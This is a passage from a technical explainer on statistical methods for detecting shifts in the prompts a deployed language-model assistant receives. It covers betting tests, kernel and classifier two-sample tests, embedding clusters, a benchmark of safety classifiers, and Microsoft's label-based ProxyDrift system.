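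A betting test, unlike a CUSUM chart with fixed scores, lets the gambler change the feature as prompts arrive. Zhou and colleagues relied on this when they had a language model generate yes-or-no questions about a stream of texts. In one test, they raised the share of restaurant reviews that mention ambience from 52% to 88%. The model soon generated a question about ambience, and the monitor detected the change only slightly later than one given the true shift. A fixed monitor built from sample texts about ambience was much slower, even though it targeted the right topic.

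Protecting against false alarms can make a test less sensitive. *Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time* (2026) compares tests on three data streams with artificial shifts. Depending on the stream, a betting test detected the shift in 17% to 67% of runs, while an ordinary sequential test without the betting test's guarantee against false alarms detected it in 79% to 89%. CUSUM detected it in at most 14% of runs in that set-up.

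Increases in rare kinds of prompts are still hard to detect. The March sample is compatible with a harmful share of up to 0.3%, so a cautious office would set μ to 0.3%. If the true share were 0.5%, wealth would take about 5,400 prompts to reach 20, even with a perfect safety classifier and the ideal bet.

### Frozen and rolling references

A monitor can compare new prompts with a frozen reference set, which stays fixed, or a rolling one, which moves forward with the traffic and so can miss gradual change. Suppose the office's formula requests had risen by one percentage point a month since March. Comparing each month with the previous one would give an expected z-score below 1 every time, but comparing June with March would give about 2.7, above the usual threshold of 1.96.

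The frozen reference has the opposite fault of repeatedly raising alarms about changes the operator has already accepted. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) reports both problems in simulated groups of AI agents. Fixed limits raised repeated alarms as the agents learned normally, while limits based on the latest 200 steps shifted with a slow harmful change and mostly missed it.

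Leong recommends a rolling reference for long deployments but did not test how well it works under gradual, harmless drift. An operator can run a fixed reference alongside a rolling one and use them for different decisions. The office's March prompts are also its test set, so an alarm against them means that the March score may no longer describe performance on current work. An alarm against last week's prompts is a reason to look for a recent event.

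### Window length, calendars and launches

A short window fills quickly with new prompts after a sudden change, but it is noisy. For a single comparison at the 5% level, the KS threshold is about 0.19 with 100 prompts in each set, compared with 0.061 with 1,000. A window of 100 office prompts from October would have a 61% chance of containing no harmful prompts. Detecting small or rare shifts requires longer windows or a method that accumulates evidence.

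A window that holds a fixed number of prompts covers more time when traffic is light. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) found that students' questions peaked before exams and fell during the autumn break. The assistants had fewer than 50 conversations before dawn in the whole semester. A window of the latest 100 prompts could therefore cover one evening before an exam but several days during a holiday.

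The mix of requests also changes with the time of day, the day of the week and the date. In its June report on Claude use, Anthropic (2026) found that personal conversations made up about 35% of chat traffic on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. A monitor that compared this share in 1,000 weekend prompts and 1,000 weekday prompts would get a z-score of about 6 every Saturday. Recipe requests were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply two days later.

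Comparing each Saturday with earlier Saturdays removes the weekly cycle but leaves fewer prompts for each comparison. A seven-day window also removes the cycle and keeps more prompts, but it is slower to reveal a shift. For tax deadlines and school terms, the natural reference is the same period a year earlier, though a new product won't have that data.

Seasonal changes can coincide with lasting ones. In its March 2026 report, *Learning Curves*, Anthropic found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude conversations between November and February. Some countries were on winter break during the second sample. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the report put the fall at 12 percentage points in those countries and 5 elsewhere. The holidays therefore explain only part of the fall. More casual users were also signing up around February, when Anthropic ran a Super Bowl advertising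 campaign. The newest users devoted 44% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 38% for people who had joined a year earlier.

An operator knows the date of a launch or advertising campaign in advance, so can expect an alarm. Monitoring existing customers separately helps, because newcomers can change the overall mix while everyone else behaves as before, as Hicke and Tomlinson found on Bing Copilot. If the new mix persists, the old thresholds no longer suit it. Xie advises suspending calibration guarantees after such a break and rebuilding them on the new traffic.

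### A benchmark with four safety classifiers

Leong's study directly tests stream monitoring in front of language models. It covers two small safety classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two built on large language models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each test stream began with 500 harmless prompts and continued with 300 from one of five altered collections. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 classifier scores with the same number from the start of the stream. Twenty random repetitions of every combination made 800 runs.

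Leong counted a run as a success if the alarm came after the change and the monitor raised no alarm on a matching stream without a change. The monitor succeeded in 694 of the 800 runs (86.8%). It eventually raised an alarm on every shifted stream, so the other 106 runs failed because of false alarms. The average delay in successful runs was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. The shorter window produced slightly more false alarms.

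The delay depended on both the classifier and the kind of shift. These averages, in prompts, combine both window lengths:

| Shifted prompts | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, reworded | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Rewritten in Singlish (Singaporean English) | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long texts with a harmful passage | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
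| Public collections of jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass safety rules) | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Harmful requests with computer-generated suffixes | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

The row on long texts is misleading because the software truncated every text to 1,000 characters. In 200 of the 300 examples, the classifiers received only the harmless text around the harmful passage. For those 200, the monitor detected that the surrounding text was unusual.

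The benchmark is also much easier than most real monitoring. The streams switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. Leong states that the results measure detection of a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy, so an alarm does not show that the classifier has begun to make more mistakes. In a simulation with smaller changes, the KS monitor needed shifted prompts to make up 20% of traffic before it detected them in at least 80% of runs. CUSUM did so at 4%, after about 930 prompts. The harmful share in the office is only 0.5%, below both levels. Both monitors also started exactly when the shift did, which would rarely happen in practice.

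The betting test did not raise alarms faster than the KS monitor. When Leong gave both methods the same 500 reference scores, the betting test took 35.7 prompts on average and the KS monitor took 27.5. An earlier version of the study had reported that the betting test had an advantage on weak shifts, but Leong withdrew that claim after finding that the advantage came from giving the KS monitor a smaller reference set.

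False alarms would be a serious problem at scale. Across the benchmark, 5.6% of the unchanged streams of 500 prompts set off an alarm. At that rate, a service that receives 100,000 prompts a day would get about 11 false alarms daily. Leong also combined harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and longer conversations, to resemble production traffic. With this mixed traffic, the false alarm rate for the DeBERTa classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, then fell to 2.6% after Leong recalibrated the threshold on the mixed traffic. For CUSUM, one run of this experiment gave false alarms on nearly every stream and another showed almost no change, and Leong could not reconcile the two results.

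### Adapting after an alarm

Leong also tested an automatic response to alarms, based on conformal prediction. This method replaces the classifier's single label with a set of plausible labels, calibrated to contain the correct one 90% of the time. If a set contains both "safe" and "unsafe", or neither, the classifier abstains. After an alarm, the system weights each calibration example by an estimate of Q(x)/P(x), the same ratio used to correct a test score for a changed mix of prompts. It estimates the ratio by training a simple model to distinguish old embeddings from new ones.

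This reweighting failed without any visible error for three of the four classifiers. The simple model separated old examples from new ones perfectly, so every old example received the same minimum weight and the calibration stayed almost unchanged. On reworded harmful requests, the share of Llama Guard's prediction sets that contained the correct label fell by 71.5 percentage points, and reweighting recovered only 1.5 of those points. For DeBERTa, the fourth classifier, reweighting recovered 39 of the 51.5 points lost.

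In a test on the jailbreak collections, compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers prevented the collapse. Llama Guard's sets then contained the correct label 88.5% of the time instead of 55.5%. However, all the calibration examples were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so the mix of labels had changed too. Weighting by inputs alone is not designed to correct that.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines detection and adaptation in one betting test. For each new case, it measures how unusual the model's error is by finding the share of calibration cases with a larger error, breaking ties at random. If nothing has changed, this share is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so its mean is 0.5 and the gambler can bet on it without estimating μ. The probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches c by chance is at most 1/c.

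A second betting test monitors only the inputs. When it detects a shift, the main test starts weighting the calibration cases by an estimate of Q(x)/P(x). If the weights correct for the new mix of inputs, the main test does not raise an alarm. If it still raises one, either the inputs have shifted too far for reweighting to correct or the correct answers have changed. Prinster and colleagues infer a change in the correct answers when the main test raises an alarm and the input test does not.

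On medical spending data, the researchers introduced an input shift that did not make the model's prediction ranges less reliable. The standard betting test raised an alarm, while the weighted test adapted to the shift and did not. The researchers also changed the correct answers in three tables of data. The weighted test detected these changes after 116 to 190 cases on average, while an earlier method that tracked the model's errors directly took 537 to 803.

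Prinster and colleagues tested their method on tables and images, not prompts, and two problems make it hard to use on a chatbot. The main test needs the correct answer for every new case, which operators of language models rarely have. The adaptation also relies on the kind of density-ratio estimate that collapsed for three of Leong's classifiers. The input test needs no answers, so the office could run it on its own, but it would raise alarms about harmless shifts as well as harmful ones.

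## Monitors that compare embeddings of prompts

A test on length, language or topic detects a change only if somebody chose the right feature beforehand. Comparing embeddings avoids that choice. The monitor sends each prompt through an embedding model, which returns a list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers. Each list is treated as a point, so the office's 1,000 March prompts and 1,000 October prompts form two sets of points. The monitor raises an alarm if the distance between the two sets is large enough.

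The operator first has to decide what text to embed. If an employee attaches a 20-page contract and asks for a summary, the embedding mostly reflects the contract. Software that cuts off long texts, as it did in Leong's benchmark, may drop the request altogether. Operators often scale embeddings to length 1 and compare them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for those at right angles.

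### The distance between averages

The simplest monitor averages the embeddings in each of two sets of prompts and measures the distance between the averages. If r is the typical distance of a single prompt's embedding from the average, two samples of 1,000 prompts will have averages about 0.045r apart by chance (r × √(2/1,000)), even if nothing has changed.

Suppose the average formula request is also a distance r from the average of the other prompts. The rise from 5% to 12% then moves the October average by 0.07r. Combined with the chance difference, this shift puts the averages about 0.083r apart, nearly twice the usual distance, so the monitor would probably detect the change.

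The five fake-invoice prompts are a distance r from the average and move it by only 0.5% of r. They increase the gap between the averages from 0.0447r to 0.0450r, and no threshold could distinguish that increase from chance.

A monitor that compares average embeddings also misses changes that cancel out. If half the staff began to write more formally and the other half more casually, the average could stay the same.

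### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole distributions instead of averages. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest difference in average value that any smooth function, from a suitably limited class, can have between the two sets. In practice, the monitor calculates it from the similarities between pairs of prompts:

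MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are the embeddings of two different March prompts, y and y′ are those of two different October prompts, and k, called a kernel, measures how similar two embeddings are. If nothing has changed, a March prompt is on average as similar to an October prompt as to another March prompt, and the terms cancel. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / γ²), which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. With this kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are the same. If the kernel is instead the dot product of the two embeddings, MMD is the distance between the average March embedding and the average October embedding.

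The bandwidth γ determines how close two prompts must be to count as similar. A common rule sets it to the median distance between all pairs of prompts. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) found that this rule gave the most sensitive test in one simulation, but that much larger bandwidths worked better in another.

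An MMD of 0.03 means little by itself, so the monitor needs a threshold from the data. A permutation test provides one:

1. Calculate MMD for the March and October prompts.
2. Pool all 2,000 prompts, shuffle them, and call the first 1,000 "March" and the rest "October".
3. Calculate MMD for the shuffled sets, and repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Raise an alarm if the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

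Setting the threshold by shuffling prompts keeps the false alarm rate at 5% for any sample size, as *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) explains, provided the prompts are independent. If a few employees send long runs of related prompts, the office should keep each employee's prompts together when shuffling. The same procedure can set a threshold for any other distance in this section.

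The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of prompts. The office has about two million pairs, which a computer can handle easily, but a service that compares a million prompts with another million has about two trillion. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) describes a version of the test that is hundreds of times faster but loses a factor of about √2 in power, the ability to detect real changes.

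MMD detects a handful of new prompts no better than the average does. If a group's share of traffic rises by a fraction s, the overall squared MMD increases by roughly s² times the squared MMD between that group and the rest. For formula requests, s² is 0.07², or 0.0049, which is about 200 times larger than the 0.005², or 0.000025, for the harmful prompts.

### A classifier trained to tell old prompts from new

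*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) turns the comparison into a prediction task. The operator labels every March prompt 0 and every October prompt 1, trains a classifier to predict the label on some of the shuffled prompts, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the two months have the same distribution, no classifier can do better than guessing, so accuracy should be close to 50%.

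If the office sets aside 1,000 of its 2,000 prompts for testing, a classifier that guesses at random would score above 52.6% only 5% of the time. The best possible rule would label every formula request and every harmful prompt "October" and everything else "March". It would be right for 1,075 of the 2,000 prompts, or 53.75%, so on the test prompts it would pass the 52.6% threshold and raise an alarm only about three quarters of the time. The chi-square test on formula requests is much more sensitive to the same change. If the harmful prompts were the only difference, the best possible accuracy would be 50.25%.

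Holding back more prompts makes the accuracy estimate more precise but leaves fewer to train on. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested the method on papers from a machine-learning conference, holding back 138 to 394 papers. A small neural network distinguished every tested pair of research fields, such as Bayesian methods and neuroscience, in every trial. MMD distinguished them in 88% to 100% of trials. But these were complete changes of subject, and most input shifts only change the mix of prompts.

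The method also helps explain an alarm. The operator can sort the October prompts by the classifier's confidence that they are new and read those at the top.

### Clusters of reference prompts

Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked for Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring software, published an early system for text in 2023. It divides the reference embeddings into a fixed number of clusters with k-means, an algorithm that gives each cluster a centre and assigns every text to the nearest one. The system then keeps the centres fixed, assigns each new text to the nearest centre, and uses the Jensen-Shannon measure to compare how the reference and new texts are distributed across the clusters.

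The researchers tested the system on newsgroup posts, online comments and Amazon food reviews. For the posts and comments, they created shifts by changing the share of some categories. For the reviews, they compared 2006 and 2007 with later years. They tried six embedding methods. Two OpenAI models and Google's Universal Sentence Encoder responded well to the shifts, while Word2Vec, an older method based on single words, consistently did poorly. Adding clusters made the measure more sensitive, up to about six to ten clusters, and longer embeddings helped up to about 256 dimensions. The study did not report how often a threshold would cause false alarms.

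If the office's formula requests form their own cluster, the monitor finds the same rise from 50 to 120 as a topic count would, even if nobody has defined the topic. But k-means may group them with other spreadsheet questions. If the cluster also contains 150 other March prompts, the z-score for its growth falls from 5.6 to about 3. More clusters would separate the two kinds, but each would contain fewer prompts and vary more by chance. Gupta and colleagues suggest using as many clusters as possible while keeping enough texts in each.

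The fake-invoice prompts have no cluster of their own because nothing like them existed in March. The monitor would assign them to the nearest existing cluster, perhaps one of about 150 requests for help with emails. The size of such a cluster typically differs by about 16 prompts between two samples of unchanged traffic, so five extra prompts would go unnoticed.

### MAUVE

MAUVE also compares the sizes of clusters, but it clusters both sets together, so a new kind of text can get its own cluster. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (*MAUVE*, 2021) designed it to measure how closely text from a language model resembles human writing. Researchers have since applied it to prompts, and a later section gives its scores on real traffic.

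Let P and Q be the shares of the two sets in each cluster. MAUVE avoids infinite values of the Kullback-Leibler divergence D by comparing each set with a mixture of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, where λ is between 0 and 1. Each value of λ gives a point with these coordinates:

(exp(−c × D(Q‖R)), exp(−c × D(P‖R)))

The constant c sets the scale. The first coordinate falls when Q contains kinds of text that are rare in P, and the second falls when Q lacks kinds that are common in P. As λ varies, the points trace a curve, and the MAUVE score is the area under it. The score is 1 if the two distributions are identical and approaches 0 as the shift between them grows.

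If the clustering separates formula requests perfectly from everything else, the rise from 5% to 12% lowers the score only to about 0.996 with c = 5, although the change is far too large to be chance. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, warn that the absolute score means little because it depends on the settings and the number of texts. They recommend using it for comparisons, such as whether June or October is further from March.

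They also recommend at least 1,000 texts in each set, which the office just reaches. Smaller samples tend to give scores that are too high. K-means starts from random positions, so an operator should repeat the calculation and report how much the score varies. MAUVE did not always distinguish human from machine text in passages shorter than 256 tokens (about 190 words), and many prompts are shorter than that. But in those tests the model and the human writers continued the same opening passages, so the two sets shared their topics. Prompts on different topics may be easier to tell apart.

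### Nearest neighbours

*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, July 2026) proposes a test that treats the reference set differently from the new one. The test pools both sets, finds the nearest neighbours of each reference text, and counts how many of those neighbours are also reference texts. If the sets are the same size and have the same distribution, about half should be. A higher share means that the new texts lie elsewhere in the embedding space.

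The researchers tried the test on artificial data with 2 to 2,500 dimensions. MMD was better at detecting a change in the average, but the new test was best at detecting a change in spread. They also compared research abstracts written by people with abstracts written by GPT-4. The test separated the two reliably with enough texts, but its built-in formula for the threshold gave the wrong false alarm rate on real embeddings, so they had to shuffle labels as in the permutation test. In a third experiment, they compared a model's internal representations of a prompt and of its answer to detect invented facts. They didn't try the test on user traffic.

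The test would probably miss both changes in the office. If every prompt's nearest neighbour is of the same kind, about 509 of the 1,000 March prompts would have another March prompt as their nearest neighbour, which is less than one standard deviation above the roughly 500 expected if nothing had changed. The harmful prompts hardly affect the count, because they are far from the March prompts and so are rarely their nearest neighbours.

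To find rare prompts unlike any in March, the office can measure the distance from each October prompt to the closest March prompt. Sorting the October prompts from farthest to nearest puts the unfamiliar ones first, however rare they are. If the office set a cutoff that 1% of ordinary prompts exceed, a reviewer would read about 15 prompts, five of them harmful. Because this method detects out-of-distribution prompts rather than drift, some prompts will need review even in a month without drift. It also works only if the embedding model places a request for a fake invoice far from a request for a real one.

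### Intent and format

Embedding models often place texts on the same topic close together even when they differ in other important ways. Naser Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, measured this for sentiment in film reviews, using eleven embedding models. A simple classifier could tell positive from negative sentences with up to 91.3% accuracy, so the embeddings contained information about sentiment. Yet the average cosine similarity between sentences with the same sentiment was only 0.003 to 0.064 higher than between sentences with opposite sentiments.

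Naser Moghadasi attributes this to training. Developers train embedding models to match texts on the same subject, such as a question and its answer, and "this film is superb" has the same subject as "this film is dreadful". In the four models for which the paper gives a figure, the direction that separates positive from negative texts accounted for only 2.4% to 6.7% of the variation between embeddings. A distance combines differences along all directions, so a difference along this one has little effect on it.

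Fraudulent intent may be just as hard to detect from distances between embeddings, though the study did not test this. An email that asks a colleague to pay a fake invoice has nearly the same subject and wording as a genuine one. A classifier trained to tell old prompts from new ones could in principle find the direction in embedding space that separates fraudulent emails from genuine ones, but five examples would give it little to learn from.

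A small extra network, trained on 4,000 labelled sentences, made the embeddings separate text by sentiment 7 to 61 times as strongly. It also made them much worse at measuring general similarity. An operator with thousands of labelled examples of fraud could instead train a fraud classifier and monitor its scores.

Embeddings also capture format poorly. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 500 pairs of answers from language models. Embedding similarity had a correlation of only 0.14 with similarity in the use of lists, 0.08 with similarity in length and −0.02 with similarity in headings. By contrast, when people rated how similar a subset of the pairs were in form, their ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with similarity in the use of lists. The study examined answers, but if the same holds for prompts, an embedding monitor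 could miss a change from short questions to long structured instructions on the same subjects, which a KS test on length would catch.

Embeddings reflect writing style to some extent. *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (2025) found that style affects how widely embeddings spread, even when the topic stays the same. An operator can check a particular model by rewriting some prompts in another format or with another intent and measuring how far their embeddings move.

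### High dimensions

A longer embedding can hold more information, but it can also make a shift harder to detect. Reddi and colleagues simulated pairs of distributions and added dimensions while keeping the information that distinguished them constant. In one simulation, the distributions' means differed by 1 in the first dimension and were equal in all others. The power of MMD fell as the number of dimensions grew, whatever the kernel bandwidth. Gretton and colleagues had shown that the error in estimating MMD does not depend on the number of dimensions, but a precise estimate is not enough to detect a shift if MMD itself becomes very small.

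When a monitor measures the distance between average embeddings, each extra dimension adds random variation to that distance, even if the shift does not affect that dimension. If the dimensions are independent and have equal variance, using a hundred times as many makes a fixed shift ten times smaller relative to this variation.

The problem is smaller for real embeddings than this calculation suggests, because their dimensions carry overlapping information. Gupta and colleagues found little benefit from using more than 256 randomly chosen dimensions of embeddings that had as many as 1,536. Compressing embeddings can therefore reduce the noise with little loss of information about common topics. But compression methods usually keep the directions in which prompts vary most, and a rare kind of request contributes little to that variation, so the information that distinguishes it may be lost.

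### A changed embedding model

Embeddings from different models are not directly comparable, because each model may give the same prompt a very different embedding. If the provider replaces the embedding model between March and October, a monitor that compares new October embeddings with stored March ones would report a large shift even if users' prompts had not changed.

The office can avoid this by embedding its March prompts again with the new model, which is easy for 1,000 prompts. It is more work for a large service and impossible for an operator who deleted the prompts for privacy and kept only their embeddings. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) partly solves this problem for search systems with a small learned function that converts new embeddings into the old format. With it, searches found 95% to 99% as many of the right results as they would have after embedding everything again.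 A drift detector may be more sensitive to the remaining error, which affects every new prompt and could itself set off an alarm. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) argues that reusing old embeddings only postpones the work of replacing them.

Embedding a fixed list of prompts every week, like the earlier check for silent updates, would reveal such a change.

Safety classifiers that take embeddings as input can have the same problem. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues tested this in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (March 2026). They used two small Qwen models to compute embeddings of 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and trained a simple classifier on these embeddings. They then froze the classifier and added random noise to the embeddings of the test comments to simulate an update of the underlying model.

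Without noise, the classifier gave a toxic comment a higher score than a harmless one 85% to 90% of the time. With noise of 0.028 in each number, this fell to about 50%, the level of random guessing. The classifier's average confidence fell much less, from 0.85 to 0.73, and the classifier was more than 80% confident in 72% of its mistakes. An operator who monitored only its confidence could easily overlook the failure.

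The noise was much larger than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. They describe noise of 0.02 as a turn of about one degree, but random noise of 0.02 in each of 896 numbers has a total length of about 0.6, which turns an embedding of length 1 by about 31 degrees. A monitor that compared the embeddings themselves would probably raise an alarm at once.

The researchers also report a similar collapse after adding the same small vector to every embedding, which is hard to explain. The addition should shift all the scores by nearly the same amount, leaving their order, and therefore this measure of accuracy, almost unchanged.

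Real updates also differ from random noise, which moves each text's embedding independently and destroys information. A new model changes all the embeddings in a partly systematic way, or Vejendla's conversion function could not have worked so well. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that real updates may behave differently.

The advice to retrain safety classifiers after every model update is still sensible, because there is no reason to expect a classifier to work on embeddings from a model it was not trained with. The experiment does not show how much accuracy a classifier would lose after a typical update. An operator can measure this loss by testing the classifier on labelled prompts before switching to the new model.

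### From an alarm to an explanation

An embedding monitor can give an operator a distance, the cluster that changed most and some example prompts. An operator using MMD can also find examples by subtracting each prompt's average similarity to the March prompts from its average similarity to the October prompts, then reading the prompts with the highest differences. In the office, these would mostly be formula requests.

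Gupta and colleagues describe such an investigation at an online design platform that monitored what users typed into its search bar. The system compared a reference set of 500,000 searches with 1.3 million later ones, day by day, for two and a half months. In the fifth week the distance rose and stayed high. Most of the rise came from a single cluster, which contained gibberish and non-English searches. The company then found that, that same week, it had changed how its software processed such searches.

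Customers told the researchers they wanted to know what each cluster contained, so the system began to show its typical texts and most distinctive words. Operators can now also have a language model name the clusters, as a later section describes. But if the office saw the word "column" and ten requests for formulas, someone who knows the business would still have to find out whether the accountants had taken on new work, the company had hired more of them, or somebody had connected the assistant to the spreadsheet program.

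## Sorting prompts into a fixed set of named categories

If an operator sorts prompts into named categories beforehand, a shift can be described directly, for example as "more requests for spreadsheets", whereas an alarm from an embedding monitor still has to be interpreted. A language model can do the sorting, and if it runs where the prompts are stored, nobody has to read them. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used this method in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). According to the HBS AI Institute, they classified about 1.1 million conversations without any researcher seeing a message.

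Levit and colleagues give the most detailed account of using such labels to check a test set against live traffic. They call their Microsoft system ProxyDrift.

### Labels in place of prompts

After each session, a language model inside Microsoft's protected environment labels the interaction on 17 dimensions, and ordinary software measures another four. Only these labels and measurements leave the environment.

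| Group | Dimensions | Examples of what the labels record |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and style | 6 | Summarization or troubleshooting; formal or informal wording |
| Tone | 3 | Frustration; urgency |
| Requested output | 5 | Report, email or spreadsheet; brief or detailed |
| Content | 3 | Law, health or business; general terms or specific names and numbers |
| Measured properties | 4 | Language; length in words; length in characters; attached files |

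The prompt "I need a formula to total column B before my 3 o'clock meeting" might be labelled informal, urgent and business-related. Some dimensions allow several labels, since a user can ask for both research and a document in one prompt. The model rates its confidence in each label from 1 to 5, and can return "unknown". If its output breaks the required format, the software sends it a description of the error and retries, up to ten times.

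Every day, programs count how often each label occurs and how often each pair of labels occurs together. They keep separate counts for each product feature, such as creating documents.

### The alignment score

Levit and colleagues reduce the comparison between live traffic and the test set to one number, in three steps.

1. For each dimension, they calculate the Jensen-Shannon distance d between the live shares and the test set's shares. They chose this measure because it reacts strongly when users often ask for something that the test set lacks.
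2. They shuffle the test set's shares among the categories 50,000 times and average the resulting distances. The dimension's alignment is max(0, 1 − d / average shuffled distance). It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 if the test set is no closer to live traffic than a random rearrangement.
3. They take a weighted average over all the dimensions.

The second step shuffles shares among the categories, so "email" might receive the share that belonged to "report", whereas the permutation test used with embeddings shuffles individual prompts. Shuffling shares provides a scale for judging the distance but not a false alarm rate.

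In the third step, experts first give each dimension an importance weight w. A change in what users want counts for more than a change in how formally they write. The calculation then reduces the weight of dimensions that overlap, as word count and character count do. It ranks the dimensions by w × H, where H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly prompts are spread over the categories. It multiplies the weight of each dimension i by

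g_i = max(0, 1 − 0.8 × Σ MI(i, j) / H_i)

where the sum runs over all dimensions j ranked higher. MI is mutual information, and MI(i, j) / H_i is the fraction of the uncertainty about dimension i that disappears once dimension j is known. If the number of characters removes 90% of the uncertainty about the number of words, word count keeps 28% of its weight.

Adding up the overlaps can discount a dimension too much. If two higher-ranked dimensions each remove the same 65% of the uncertainty about a third, the sum is 130% and the third gets no weight, although 35% of its information is new.

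Levit and colleagues call a score below one third "bad" and a score of two thirds or more "good". A hand-made set of Excel test prompts scored 0.284 when they compared it with a week of traffic from April 2026.

### The office assistant's score

The office's test set contains 5% formula requests and 95% other prompts, while live traffic in October contains 12% and 88%. The Jensen-Shannon distance is 0.108. With only two categories, half of the shuffles leave the test shares as they are. The other half swap them, so that 95% of the test set would be formula requests, and the distance is 0.767. The average is 0.438, which gives

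alignment = 1 − 0.108 / 0.438 = 0.75

The score is still "good", even though formula requests have more than doubled. It is high because it compares the real change with an unrealistic alternative, a test set made up almost entirely of formula requests. The share of formula requests would have to pass about 15% before the score stopped being "good", and about 31% before it became "bad".

The score also depends on the number of categories. If the office counts the five harmful prompts as a third category, alignment rises to 0.81, even though the test set has no prompts in that category. Adding a category with no prompts would raise it to 0.83. In both cases, many shuffles move a large share of prompts into an empty or nearly empty category, which increases the average shuffled distance. A fixed threshold is therefore not equally strict for a dimension with four values and one with 25.

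Averaging over dimensions can also hide a change. If the office monitored 21 independent dimensions with equal weights and the other 20 matched perfectly, its overall score would be 0.99. Even if the remaining dimension had an alignment of zero, the overall score would still be 0.95. Operators therefore need to look at the score for each dimension, which ProxyDrift also reports.

A better threshold would depend on how much the change lowers the expected score. The earlier limit of a ten-point rise in formula requests is an example, since a rise of that size would lower the expected score by three points. The "good" band also ends at a rise of about ten points, but only by coincidence. If the assistant had answered only 20% of formula requests correctly, the tolerable rise would be about four points. October's rise of seven would exceed that, but the alignment score would still be 0.75.

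### Writing test prompts from the labels

When the test set no longer matches live traffic, ProxyDrift draws new combinations of labels and has a language model write a prompt for each. Microsoft's engineers can't copy recent prompts into the test set because they aren't allowed to read them.

Drawing each label separately would produce prompts that hardly any user would send, such as a request for a legal document in a casual tone. Levit and colleagues avoid this with a Chow-Liu tree, a method from 1968. They calculate the mutual information for all 210 pairs of dimensions, then link the dimensions into the tree with the highest total mutual information. The dimension with the most links becomes the root. The program draws a label for the root according to each label's share of live traffic, then draws each linked label according to how often it occurs with the one before. For instance,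 if the root is the type of output and the program draws "email", it then draws a tone according to how common each tone is in requests for emails.

Small samples can make unrelated dimensions look related, so the program multiplies each pair's mutual information by N / (N + 5ab), where N is the number of interactions and a and b are the numbers of categories. For intent (25 categories) and subject (21 categories), this factor is one half at 2,625 interactions. Small samples also make the mix of labels within a rare category unreliable, so the program blends it with the overall mix. The overall mix's weight is the square root of a chi-square test's p-value, which is 10% at a p-value of 0.01 and 50% at 0.25.

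For Excel documents, about 1,000 sets of labels drawn with the tree scored 0.917 for alignment with live traffic, compared with 0.897 for labels drawn separately. Levit and colleagues attribute the difference to the tree's more realistic combinations. However, the score compares each dimension on its own, so it does not measure how realistic the combinations are. The difference is also small and may be due to chance. Both methods copy the live counts, so high scores are unsurprising.

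The tree can still capture changes that the alignment score misses. If the office's English and French speakers swapped tasks, as in the earlier example, the counts of label pairs would change but the alignment score would not. If the tree linked language to task, the next batch of test prompts would reflect the swap.

To check whether the generated prompts looked natural, Levit and colleagues had a language model try to tell 100 of them from 100 human prompts taken from feedback logs. Its accuracy was 54%, which is not significantly better than guessing. Giving it a list of typical signs of machine writing raised accuracy to 65%. The paper attributes this gain to better recognition of human prompts, but its figures show that the gain came from generated prompts, where recognition rose from 16% to 39%. Recognition of human prompts was 92% without the list and 91% with it. Without the list,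 the model had labelled most prompts of both kinds as human.

### The round-trip check

The daily counts and the generated prompts depend on accurate labels. To test the labels, Levit and colleagues took 450 sets of them, had a language model write three prompts from each set, and had the classifier label those prompts. For each dimension, they measured the distance between the original and the new label on a scale from 0 to 1. A confident disagreement counts more than a less confident one, and confusing "high" urgency with "medium" counts less than confusing it with "low".

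The mean distance was 0.282 in the first run. Prompts written from the same labels gave similar errors, which suggested that certain categories were regularly confused. The researchers then merged categories that the model could not distinguish, split broad ones, added and removed dimensions, and rewrote the definitions. The mean distance fell to 0.158, and the number of label sets that failed to complete the round trip, typically because the classifier could not produce valid output, fell from 31 to 2.

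Some of this improvement may come from removing the dimensions that the model confused most, which lowers the average without improving any other label. Some categories also remain unreliable. The classifier often labels prompts that express curiosity or uncertainty as neutral, so an increase in uncertain users would look smaller than it is. For the type of output, Levit and colleagues report a score of 0.95 and call it near-perfect, but that score is adjusted upward for the number of categories. Without the adjustment, it is about 84%.

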